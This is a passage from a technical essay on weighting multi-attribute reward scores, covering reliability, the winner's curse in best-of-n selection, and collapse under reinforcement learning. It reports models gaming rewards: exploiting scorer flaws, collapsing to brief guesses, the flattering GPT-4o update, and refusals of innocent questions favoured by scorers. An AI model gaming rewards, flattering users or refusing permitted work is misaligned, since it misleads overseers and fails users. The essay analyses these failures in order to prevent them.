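| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.96 | −0.28 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

For two scores with equal spread and independent errors, the formula simplifies. If $\bar R$ is the average of their reliabilities and $r$ is the correlation between the scores themselves, then

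$$\rho_{\text{sum}} = \frac{\bar R + r}{1 + r}, \qquad \rho_{\text{difference}} = \frac{\bar R - r}{1 - r}$$

Some weightings are noisy even when each head is very reliable. ArmoRM's helpfulness and correctness scores correlated at 0.98 on Tsoi and Dönmez's responses. Even if each head had a reliability of 0.99, half of the variance in the difference between the two scores would be noise. Noise would make up less of it if the heads shared some of their errors, but nobody has measured how much error they share.

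### Finding the least reliable weighting

With many heads, trying weightings one at a time is slow, and the worst one may not be obvious. It is the weighting with the smallest ratio of true variance to error variance, $w^\top T w / w^\top E w$. Setting the derivative of this ratio to zero gives

$$T w = \lambda E w$$

A weighting that satisfies this equation is called a generalised eigenvector of the two matrices. The number $\lambda$ is its ratio of true to error variance, so its reliability is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Standard numerical software finds all of these weightings, one for each head. Of all possible weightings, the one with the smallest $\lambda$ is the least reliable and the one with the largest is the most reliable.

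In the example with independent errors, equal weights have $\lambda = 7.6$ and opposite weights have $\lambda = 0.4$, which again gives reliabilities of 0.88 and 0.29. The most and least reliable directions are less symmetrical when one head is noisier. If the second head's error variance is 0.8 instead of 0.2, the least reliable direction is at −47 degrees, with a reliability of 0.14, and the most reliable is at 13 degrees, which puts most of the weight on the less noisy head.

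Developers observe only the covariance of the scores, $T + E$, so they have to estimate $E$ separately, for example from repeated judgments of the same responses, and subtract it. The resulting estimate of $T$ is least trustworthy where the true variance is small, which is where it matters most here. The subtraction can even leave a negative variance, which is impossible and means that the estimate of $E$ is wrong.

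### How noisy the HelpSteer2 ratings are

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the reliability of a single HelpSteer2 rater by comparing each rater with the others who rated the same response. The released labels combine three raters' scores, and averaging removes some of the noise. If one rater has reliability $R$, the Spearman–Brown formula of 1910 gives the reliability of a mean of three as $3R/(1+2R)$.

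The table combines these estimates with the correlations that Wang and colleagues report for HelpSteer2. The last two columns show the results of applying the sum and difference formulas to the three-rater figures, with all ratings scaled to the same spread.

| Rating | One rater | Mean of three | Correlation with helpfulness | Helpfulness plus this rating | Helpfulness minus this rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
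| Helpfulness | 0.62 | 0.83 | – | – | – |
| Correctness | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.91 | impossible |
| Coherence | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Complexity | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Verbosity | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Coherence has the least reliable labels because true coherence varies little between responses. Most responses in HelpSteer2 are coherent (the average rating is 3.64 out of 4), and the true variance is only 0.22, compared with 1.34 for helpfulness. The estimated error variance of a three-rater mean is slightly lower for coherence (0.21) than for helpfulness (0.27). Clearer guidelines and the removal of unreliable annotators raised agreement on every attribute during data collection, but coherence still tied with complexity for the lowest agreement.

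A weighting that rewards coherence and penalizes helpfulness therefore relies on noisy labels. Someone might use one to collect fluent but useless answers as training examples for a detector, but only about a third of the variance in the target score would reflect real differences between answers.

Penalising verbosity looks much safer. Helpfulness and verbosity ratings are almost unrelated in HelpSteer2, so reversing the sign of the verbosity weight barely lowers reliability. On the original 0–4 scale, a score that weights helpfulness at 0.8 and verbosity at −0.6 has a reliability of 0.80, compared with 0.82 when the verbosity weight is 0.6.

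In the older HelpSteer data, which was used to train DPA's verbosity head, only one person rated each response, and helpfulness and verbosity correlate at 0.26. If HelpSteer's raters were as consistent as HelpSteer2's, the difference between the two ratings would have a reliability of 0.37, and their sum would have a reliability of 0.63. A head can be more reliable than the ratings it was trained on, because training averages out noise over thousands of responses. But the noise also makes the head harder to check, since even a perfect head would correlate at only 0.61 with a target whose reliability is 0.37.

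The impossible entry of −1.9 for correctness shows that the formula's assumption of independent errors fails. If errors were independent, two ratings with reliabilities of 0.83 and 0.84 couldn't correlate above about 0.83, however similar the true attributes were. The observed correlation is 0.94, which requires the errors in helpfulness and correctness to correlate at 0.66 or more.

This conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of reliability estimate. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski got between 0.48 and 0.78 for a single helpfulness rater, depending on how they defined reliability. Agreement among the retained raters gives the most generous estimate, about 0.79 for both attributes. Even then, the ceiling of 0.92 is too low, and the errors would have to correlate at 0.29 or more. A halo effect is a likely cause, since the same people rated both qualities. If it affects the other attributes too,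 the table overstates the reliability of the sums and understates that of the differences.

### ENCORE

Since heads differ in reliability, a developer might want to give the noisy ones less weight. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, do this with entropy, a measure of how evenly ratings are spread over the scale. If $p_z$ is the share of responses that get rating $z$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_z p_z \log p_z$$

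It is zero when every response gets the same rating and highest when all ratings are equally common.

Li and colleagues chose ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and had Llama3-70B-Instruct rate the responses in about 70,000 preference pairs on each rule. They then measured how often each rule gave the higher rating to the response that people preferred. Rules whose ratings had higher entropy were less accurate, with a correlation across the ten rules of −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on the other. In a longer version of the paper, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found correlations of −0.94 with a smaller rating model and −0.89 with 20 rules.

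ENCORE sets the weight of rule $k$ to

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

with $\tau = 2$ by default. This is a fairly gentle penalty, since a rule whose entropy is higher by 1 gets about 61% of the weight. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's safety tests for reward models that start from two different networks.

| Weights | Llama-3.1-8B | FsfairX-Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
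| One rule at random | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| Random weights | 84.2 | 80.6 |
| Equal weights | 85.5 | 77.7 |
| Gating network | 86.0 | – |
| ENCORE | 88.5 | 83.1 |

ENCORE does best in both columns. For the Llama-3.1 model, most of the gain over equal weights comes from Do Not Answer, a set of questions that a model should refuse, where accuracy rises from 79.4% to 91.9%. For the other model, the largest gain is on harmless questions that a model should answer, where accuracy rises from 42.0% to 68.8%.

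Entropy is also a doubtful measure of noise, because real differences between responses spread the ratings out too. In HelpSteer2, the helpfulness and correctness ratings have the widest spread of the five attributes and the highest reliability, while the coherence ratings have the narrowest spread and the lowest reliability. An entropy rule would probably give the most weight to coherence, and so to the least reliable ratings.

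Li and colleagues offer a theorem that training on preferences gives high-entropy rules almost no weight, but it defines a "maximally entropic" rule as one whose ratings are no higher for correct responses than for incorrect ones. Such a rule should get no weight whatever its entropy. A rule's ratings could be spread evenly from 0 to 1 and still always be higher for the better response. The correlation between entropy and accuracy is therefore an empirical finding about these safety rules and rating models, and it may not hold for other attributes.

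### SLOP

Another approach uses the means and covariances of the scores directly. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine the scores of several models with weights that can be negative. (SLOP stands for sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, and this Wang is Ye Wang of Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories.) Their main method tunes the weights on a small set of graded answers. A variant calculates the weights from statistics:

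1. Take pairs of a correct and an incorrect response to the same question, and record how far the correct one leads on each score.
2. Calculate the average leads $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$.
3. Set the weights to $w = \Sigma^{-1}\mu$.

If the leads are normally distributed, these weights maximise the weighted score's average lead relative to the standard deviation of that lead. They also maximise the chance of ranking a pair correctly, which is $\Phi\big(\sqrt{\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function.

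Shared errors limit how much adding more scores can improve accuracy. Suppose the better response leads by 1 on average on each score, with a standard deviation of 1. A single score ranks 84% of pairs correctly, and four independent scores together rank 98% correctly. If the leads correlate at 0.5, four scores together rank only 90% correctly, and adding more cannot raise accuracy above 92%.

The same formula can give a negative weight to a score that carries useful information. For example, if the leads of two scores average 1 and 0.2, each have a standard deviation of 1, and correlate at 0.5, the formula gives the scores weights in the proportion 0.9 to −0.3. The second score is weakly informative but shares noise with the first, so subtracting some of it helps more than adding it. This unusual weighting has an accuracy of 86%, compared with 84% for the first score alone and 76% for equal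 weights.

Wang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. One of four small language models wrote up to 200 responses to each question, and all four scored each response by its average log-probability per token. The researchers used 200 questions to set the weights and another 1,119 to test them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model writing the responses | No selection | Equal weights | Means and variances | Means and full covariance | Tuned weights |
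|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 55.5 | 47.1 | 43.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 56.0 | 57.2 | 62.9 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 71.6 | 76.5 | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.3 | 83.8 | 83.7 | 84.3 |

Using the full covariance matrix clearly beats equal weights for the two Qwen models, makes little difference for Phi and fails for Gemma. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to a covariance matrix that is nearly non-invertible, so small errors in estimating it cause large errors in the weights. This can't be the whole explanation, because the version that ignores covariances avoids the problem and still does worse than equal weights. The experiment also tests only the formula, not attribute heads, because its scores are language-model probabilities.

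### When a user wants a noisy weighting

ENCORE and SLOP both choose weights to predict one fixed target, such as overall human preference or the correct answer. A user who asks for helpful but brief responses has a different target, and ENCORE can't represent that request because it never gives a negative weight. ENCORE also measures accuracy against overall preference, but a privacy rule that predicts preference badly may still measure privacy well. Replacing the user's weighting with a more reliable one would reduce the noise, but the scores would no longer reflect what the user asked for.

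Developers can instead keep the user's weights as the target and use the reliability data to estimate the attributes better. With normally distributed quantities, the best estimate of the true weighted value comes from applying the weights $(T+E)^{-1}Tw$ to the scores. This is equivalent to jointly calibrating the scores and then applying the user's own weights. In the two-score example with independent errors, if the user's weights are 0.8 and −0.6, the best weights are proportional to about 0.93 and −0.36. Using them raises the squared correlation with the true weighted value from 0.35 to 0.45 and the chance of picking the better of two random responses from 70% to 73%.

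The improvement is modest because most of the information is missing from the scores, and getting more of it takes more measurement. Raising the reliability of the plain difference from 0.29 to 0.8 would require cutting the error variance to a tenth, which means averaging ten independent measurements of each attribute instead of using one. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the measurements share.

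A highly reliable score can measure the wrong thing. For example, a head that consistently rewards length has little noise. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski reworded the prompts in HelpSteer2's validation set and scored the same responses again. For DPA's helpfulness head, the rewording accounted for only about 1% of the variance in the scores. Yet those scores had a rank correlation of 0.30 with human helpfulness ratings, and the head agreed with the raters on which of two responses to a prompt was better in 70% of cases. Noise in the human ratings explains only a small part of this disagreement.

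## What selection does to a weighted score

Reliability describes how noisy a weighted score is across all the responses a model writes. A selector keeps only the top-scoring responses, whose errors are most likely to be large and in their favour. Strict selection can also select kinds of response that nobody rated when training or checking the heads.

### The winner's curse

When several bidders estimate the value of the same item, the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated it. Smith and Winkler (2006) show more generally, in *The Optimizer's Curse*, that the option with the highest estimated value is on average worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. If the options are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 too high with three options and about 2 too high with 30.

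The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler put the average overestimate at 0.54 when the three true values are one standard deviation apart, and at 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart. The original figures of 0.22 and 0.00 were too low because of a simulation error.

For weighted scores, the size of the overestimate follows from the reliability $\rho$. Suppose the true weighted value $A$ and its error are independent and normally distributed, and measure both $A$ and the weighted score $S$ from their averages. Then

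$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid S] = \rho S$$

The highest of $n$ scores lies on average $m_n$ standard deviations above the mean, where $m_{16} = 1.77$. If the scores have standard deviation $\sigma_S$, then

$$\text{apparent gain} = m_n \sigma_S, \qquad \text{real gain} = \rho\, m_n \sigma_S$$

The illusory share of the apparent gain is therefore $1-\rho$, regardless of the number of candidates. The table applies this to the earlier example of two scores with independent errors. Their sum has a reliability of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 1.85, while their difference has a reliability of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.75.

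| Candidates | Sum, apparent gain | Sum, real gain | Difference, apparent gain | Difference, real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.91 | 1.69 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 3.28 | 2.89 | 1.32 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 4.65 | 4.11 | 1.88 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 6.01 | 5.31 | 2.43 | 0.69 |

With opposite weights, more than two thirds of the apparent gain is illusory. Drawing more candidates is also a poor substitute for better scores. Selecting from 16 candidates with a perfect scorer would raise the difference by 0.71, slightly more than selecting from 1,000 with the noisy scorer.

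Any method that ends by keeping the highest weighted score, including RPS, exaggerates in this way. Developers face the same problem when they try many weightings on a benchmark and report the accuracy of the best one. Conventional confidence intervals don't correct for this, because they are also unreliable for an option chosen because it did best (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019, *Inference on Winners*).

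Still, the real gain in the table never falls. In this model, the winner's curse means the selected response is worse than its score indicates, but picking the top score is better than picking at random.

### When scores escape the curse

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to replace each estimate with the expected true value given all the evidence. Let $D$ be everything the selector knows, and let $v_j = \mathbb{E}[A_j \mid D]$ be the score of response $j$. The selected response $J$ depends only on $D$, so

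$$\mathbb{E}[A_J \mid D] = v_J$$

On average, the selected response is then worth what its score predicts, however many candidates there were. Joint calibration ensures this for every weighting, as long as a response's own scores contain all the relevant evidence. In the example, a jointly calibrated scorer would predict a gain of 0.38 for the difference instead of 1.32.

If every candidate's weighted score is equally noisy, shrinking the scores towards the average changes the predicted gain but not the choice. If some scores are noisier than others, shrinking can also change the choice. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an accurate label of 50. The other nine have labels that can be off by as much as 19 coins, and the highest of these is 60. All nine contain 45 coins, so anyone who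 takes the box with the highest label gets five fewer coins than the accurately labelled box holds. A selector makes the same mistake if a head is noisier on some kinds of response than on others and its scores don't allow for this.

Another reader of the essay objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use, meaning the distribution of true values assumed before seeing any estimates. A learned scorer gets its prior from its training data, which may not match the responses it later scores. Suppose a head's signal is the true attribute plus noise with a variance of 0.2, and the true attribute has a variance of 0.8 in the training data. The head learns to output 0.8 times the signal. A newer language model writes more uniform responses, with a true variance of 0.2. The best estimate is now half the signal, but the head still outputs 0.8 times the signal, so when it predicts a lead of 8 points,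 the expected lead is 5.

Calibration can also hold across a mixed set of prompts without holding for any one prompt. A head may understate differences between prompts and overstate differences between responses to the same prompt, and these errors can cancel in the pooled data. The curse then still applies to best-of-n, because best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt and is affected only by the overstatement.

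Calibration is also hardest to check at the top of the range. Half of the responses that best-of-16 keeps come from the top 4.2% of candidates, and half of those that best-of-100 keeps come from the top 0.7%. A validation set of 1,000 responses has only about 42 and 7 responses in these ranges, respectively. A head's scores could be badly wrong for these responses and its average calibration error could still be small.

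### An unusual weighting selects different responses

One might expect an unusual weighting to push best-of-n further from the language model's ordinary output. In one sense it doesn't. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites a bound on the KL divergence between best-of-n's output and the model's ordinary output. (KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ.) The bound is

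$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$ this is 1.84, and the weights don't appear in it. They determine which responses the selector favours.

If the attribute scores are normally distributed with covariance matrix $C$, best-of-n raises their averages by

$$m_n \frac{C w}{\sqrt{w^\top C w}}$$

In the two-score example, best-of-16 with equal weights raises both scores by 1.64, of which 0.19 is error on average. With opposite weights, it raises the first score and lowers the second by 0.66 each, and most of each change is error. The selected response's first score is on average 0.47 too high and its second is 0.47 too low.

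A developer who checks the responses selected under equal weights learns little about those selected under opposite weights. With opposite weights, best-of-16 selects responses with an average gap of 1.32 between the two scores. Only about 4% of ordinary responses have a gap that large, and the same is true of responses selected under equal weights, because the sum and the difference are independent in this example. Among 500 responses selected under equal weights, a developer would see about 19 with such a large gap.

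The calculation also assumes that the heads are equally accurate on all responses, which is optimistic. Helpfulness and correctness usually go together, so a response that scores high on helpfulness and low on correctness is unusual. It could be a persuasive falsehood, or one of the heads could have made a mistake. If raters saw few such responses, the heads had few examples from which to learn to tell these cases apart. The harmlessness-heavy weightings that Lee and colleagues studied had this problem. They favoured refusals of innocent questions, and the training scorer overrated those refusals.

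A selector can choose only from what the language model writes, so a behaviour that appears once in a million responses will rarely be among 16 candidates. Reinforcement learning or a change to the prompt can make that behaviour common. Wahi describes a prompt revision that raised the share of answers passing a judge's test of their reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and precision at identifying defects did not change.

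### When more selection makes responses worse

As the number of candidates grows, true quality sometimes rises at first and then falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the point where the decline begins the hacking threshold. *Best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning*, an online report of an experiment, found that the correctness of answers often follows this pattern.

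The normal model above can't produce a decline, because a higher score always means higher expected quality. A decline requires that the very highest scores go to worse responses than slightly lower scores do. For example, suppose a response's quality equals its score percentile, from 0 to 1, except that the top 1% of responses have found a flaw in the scorer and are worthless. The average quality of the selected response is then

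$$\frac{n}{n+1} \times 0.99^{\,n+1}$$

| Candidates | Chance of selecting a worthless response | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.79 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.51 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |

The quality of the selected response peaks at about 10 candidates, and by 100 it is worse than that of a response chosen at random. Across randomly drawn responses, though, score percentile and quality correlate at 0.94, so an ordinary validation test would show excellent results. The safe number of candidates also depends on the weights, because a flaw that puts bad responses in the top 1% under one weighting may leave them in the middle under another. A number that is safe for equal weights may be far too many for opposite weights.

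An imperfect score doesn't always cause true quality to decline. Wahi points out that an error does no harm if it is the same for every response. Khalaf and colleagues list four possible patterns: true quality can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. They present a theorem that these are the only patterns possible for best-of-n and similar methods, given any true reward that is bounded and never negative.

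That claim is too broad. Suppose a response is good if its score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and worthless otherwise. Best-of-n then selects a good response 40% of the time with one candidate, 61% with 3, 5% with 45 and 63% with 1,000, so quality rises, falls and rises again. The claim holds for best-of-n if average true quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. That may often be true of a single score, but it is harder to assume for a weighted sum of heads with different flaws.

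Khalaf and colleagues propose limiting selection instead of always taking the top-scoring candidate. In soft best-of-n, the selector draws one of the $n$ candidates at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the candidate's score. A small $\lambda$ makes the draw nearly uniform, and a large one approximates best-of-n. Their HedgeTune algorithm searches for the $\lambda$ that gives the highest true quality. This requires measurements of true quality, which a developer would have to repeat for weightings that favour different responses.

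### Training with different weights

Reinforcement learning shifts the scores in a similar way, at least at first. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, show that for a small training step of size $\eta$, the average of attribute score $i$ changes by approximately

$$\eta \sum_{j} w_j\, \mathrm{Cov}(s_i, s_j)$$

where the covariances are between responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. This is the same product of covariances and weights as in the best-of-n formula. An attribute can therefore decline even if its weight is positive. In the two-score example, weights of 0.5 and −0.87 give the first score a total covariance of 0.5 − 0.87 × 0.72 = −0.13, so training lowers it. The scores could be perfectly accurate and this would still happen.

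The covariances change as the language model changes, so an attribute can improve early in training and get worse later. Lu and Jiang trained small models to be accurate, concise and clear, using nine existing ways of combining the three rewards. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on a maths test fell from its peak under eight of the nine, while conciseness and clarity improved, and the model failed to learn under the ninth. With the same training procedure, seven of the nine improved all three qualities on Qwen3-1.7B. Lu and Jiang's own method raises an attribute's weight when its covariance with the training signal gets too low. Its final accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B was 0.435, compared with 0.358 for a plain weighted sum, though accuracy still fell during training.

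Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, study a more extreme collapse. Their theoretical model has two yes-or-no rewards, such as correctness and brevity, and three possible actions:

- a quick guess, which always earns the brevity reward and is correct with probability $\eta$;
- a worked solution, which earns both rewards with probability $\eta$, and otherwise earns only the correctness reward with probability $\rho$ or nothing;
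- an action that earns neither reward.

With one point per reward, the guess's expected reward exceeds the solution's by $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$. If $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the guess averages 1.10 points and the solution 1.01, although the guess is correct only 10% of the time and the solution 91%. Li and colleagues prove that, when the randomness in each step is averaged out, GRPO training always ends with the guess, even if the model is initially much more likely to give the solution. The theorem covers any rule that treats the two rewards alike, never gives a lower score for an additional success, and gives a higher score for one success than for none.

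The guess is better by the standard of equal weights. The outcome is a failure only because the developer cares more about correctness than those weights reflect. Reducing the weight on brevity, $w$, may not fix this, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo the reduction. If none of eight responses is correct and two are short, the short ones get a reward of $w$ and the others get 0. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, these rewards become 1.73 and −0.58 whether $w$ is 0.1 or 0.5. When a problem is so hard that no response is correct, a small weight on brevity therefore has the same effect as a large one.

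Li and colleagues tested this by training language models on maths problems. In one version, they added a reward for responses under 200 tokens. In another, they rewarded negative final answers to imitate a faulty grader, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The table shows pass@4, the share of test problems that a model solves at least once in four attempts.

| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
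|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 other | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Gated | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With equal weights, the models in the brevity test gave bare guesses of about nine tokens. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 prevented the collapse in only one of the four cases. In the negative-answer test on the smaller model, Li and colleagues tried several weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with almost all answers negative. The larger model succeeded with the same 0.1 weight, so a weighting that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

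The last row of the table shows their remedy, trust-anchored gating, which rewards brevity only when the answer is correct. In the version they tested, a wrong answer scores 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short answer 1. On the 4-billion-parameter model, this reached 0.581, compared with 0.220 for equal weights, and responses were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. To choose which reward should act as the gate, they trained briefly on each reward separately and picked the one that changed the model least. That was correctness in every setting they tested.

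Gating would be harder to apply to learned attribute scores because it gives one quality priority, while a user who sets weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and −0.6 on verbosity has asked for a trade-off. A gate based on a helpfulness head would also pass any response that the head scores too highly.

### Does more weight raise an attribute's score?

A user who triples the weight on an attribute presumably expects more of it. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to turn written descriptions into diagrams of business processes. Automatic metrics scored each diagram's syntax, readability and similarity to a reference diagram. The researchers compared equal weights with 3:1:1 weightings that each emphasised one of these three qualities.

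For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, emphasising syntax lowered the syntax score from 0.926 to 0.662. Emphasising either of the other qualities also lowered that quality's score. Rombach and colleagues conclude that giving a quality extra weight fails to improve it, and they recommend equal weights as the default. However, these Llama runs started from a model already fine-tuned on example diagrams, and the full results are more mixed. Each cell in the table shows a quality's score under equal weights, then its score when that quality had triple weight.

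| Starting model | Syntax | Ease of reading | Similarity to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fine-tuned | 0.926 → 0.662 | 0.934 → 0.813 | 0.594 → 0.564 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 0.888 → 0.881 | 0.923 → 0.946 | 0.567 → 0.548 |
| Llama, not fine-tuned | 0.664 → 0.769 | 0.885 → 0.929 | 0.546 → 0.588 |
| Qwen, not fine-tuned | 0.875 → 0.898 | 0.920 → 0.938 | 0.601 → 0.594 |

Giving an attribute extra weight raised its average score in six of the twelve cases. The averages cover only valid diagrams, which makes some comparisons unreliable. For example, the Llama model without fine-tuning produced 88 valid diagrams out of 105 under equal weights, but only 26 when syntax had triple weight.

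Differences between training runs may explain much of this. Rombach and colleagues ran two mathematically identical implementations of the equal-weight reward. Starting from the Llama model without fine-tuning, one run scored 0.839 on syntax and the other 0.664. The lower score nearly matches the 0.662 they attribute to emphasising syntax. The experiments therefore show that more weight doesn't reliably produce more of an attribute, but they don't establish that the 3:1:1 weighting caused the collapse.

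Most of the rewards in these two sets of experiments are exact or rule-based. A program can check whether an answer matches the right one, count tokens, or test whether a diagram follows the rules. These failures therefore come from how the rewards were combined and optimised, and they don't show that any attribute score was invalid. In the maths experiments, the correctness score fell as the models stopped solving problems, so the damage was visible in the scores. An invalid score, by contrast, can stay high while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse.

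With learned rewards, both problems can occur together. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. According to Lambert's lecture summarising OpenAI's explanation, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the main rewards. Offline benchmark results looked good, and users in trials preferred the new version.

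### A fully reversed reward

The most extreme change of weight is to reverse the sign of a reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how a coding error led OpenAI researchers to do this by accident while training a language model to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. Training then favoured the continuations that the reward model scored lowest.

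Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the error also affected the penalty that kept the model close to natural language, so the text stayed fluent. The instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when continuing innocent passages. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

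A negative weight doesn't necessarily make scores meaningless. In one sense, the score worked well at the low end, because the reversed reward led to text that labelers had been told to rate as very bad, even though the labels were noisy. In a later check of the sentiment labels, two labelers chose the same continuation out of four only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

The labelers' instructions combined happiness with a rule against offensive content, so the lowest happiness scores went to offensive text rather than the sad text that the attribute's name suggests. The rule is sensible when the score has a positive weight, because it keeps offensive text out, but it determined nearly everything the model wrote when the weight was negative.

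The conditions were also unusually favourable for the reward model. In many of the paper's experiments, labelers kept rating the language model's newest outputs during training, so the reward model could learn about bad text as the language model began to write it. A fixed set of attribute heads doesn't get these updates. In the final version of the task, labelers picked the best of four continuations, which settles three of the six possible comparisons but doesn't show which rejected continuation is worst. Scores trained on such choices therefore have less information about the low end than about the top.

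Penalising verbosity carries the same risk. A user who gives it a negative weight wants concise answers, but the lowest verbosity scores might go to refusals, fragments or answers that stop halfway. Whether they do depends on what raters saw and how they scored it.

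## Checks that need no new judgments of quality

Collecting new ratings for every weighting a user might choose would be expensive. Some faults can be found without them, either by examining the scores a selector already has or by doing extra runs of the models that produce those scores.

### Judging the same response again

A language model acting as a judge can pass a response on one run and fail it on the next. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) exploit this inconsistency in *RAR²*, a method for training language models with rubrics. Each rubric is a single pass-or-fail criterion, such as "advises the patient to see a doctor", and each prompt has its own rubrics. A judge model checks every response against them, and the reward is a weighted sum of the verdicts. Some weights can be negative.

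Suppose a rubric passes half of the responses. It may separate good responses from bad ones, or the judge may in effect be flipping a coin. Let $q$ be the probability that the judge passes a particular response. The variance of a single verdict $v$ is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$$

The first term is stable contrast between responses, and the second is judge noise. If $q$ is 1 for half of the responses and 0 for the rest, all of the variance (0.25) is stable contrast. If $q$ is 0.5 for every response, the variance is still 0.25, but all of it is noise. One verdict per response can't distinguish these cases. With five verdicts per response, every response gets either zero or five passes in the first case, while most get two or three in the second.

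Yin and colleagues sample 16 responses to a prompt and judge each one five times on every rubric. If $\phi$ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same response, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of $K$ verdicts a reliability of

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\phi}{1+(K-1)\phi}$$

They estimate $\phi$ with a Bayesian model and keep a rubric if the probability that $\rho_K$ is at least one half is 0.55 or higher. With five verdicts, $\rho_K$ is at least one half when $\phi$ is at least 1/6. The prior probability of this is already 0.48, so a rubric needs only mild evidence in its favour to pass. They also keep any rubric with a very large weight, and they keep every rubric if too few responses have complete verdicts.

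Compared with plain rubric rewards that also averaged five verdicts, this gate raised scores across five test sets by an average of 3.09 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.66 points for a 30-billion-parameter one. The table shows the smaller model's results on HealthBench, which contains health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and on PRBench's standard finance and law tasks.

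| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | PRBench |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46.2 | 39.6 |
| Gate at 0.40 | 46.7 | 40.1 |
| Gate at 0.55 | 49.7 | 43.0 |
| Gate at 0.70 | 44.6 | 39.5 |
| Random removal, as many as at 0.55 | 43.1 | 38.9 |

Removing rubrics at random worsens results, so the gain comes from which rubrics the gate removes. But the method is sensitive to its threshold. At 0.70, it discards about a quarter of HealthBench's rubrics and does worse than no gate. The same judge model supplied the training rewards and the test scores, which could inflate the method's results. However, human experts also preferred the gated model's responses in blind comparisons, by 72 to 9 on HealthBench and 79 to 18 on PRBench, with the rest tied.

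Yin and colleagues call a rubric unstable if the average variance of repeated verdicts on the same response exceeds 0.05, which happens when the verdicts disagree on about a quarter of the responses. Unstable rubrics supplied more than 40% of the training signal on HealthBench. An unstable rubric can still pass the gate if the responses differ enough.

Better judge models grade more consistently, but none is fully consistent. In a separate test, three judge models each graded the same 100 PRBench responses four times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the same total all four times for 76% of the responses, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for 62%, and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash for 40%.

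Greedy decoding, in which the judge always outputs its most probable next token, is an easy way to remove the variation. It made verdicts steadier, but agreement with human experts fell by more than 15% compared with the judge's high-effort setting. A judge can be stable and still repeat the same mistakes. The same is true of attribute heads. A fixed network gives the same text the same score every time, so zero variation between runs is not evidence that a head is accurate.

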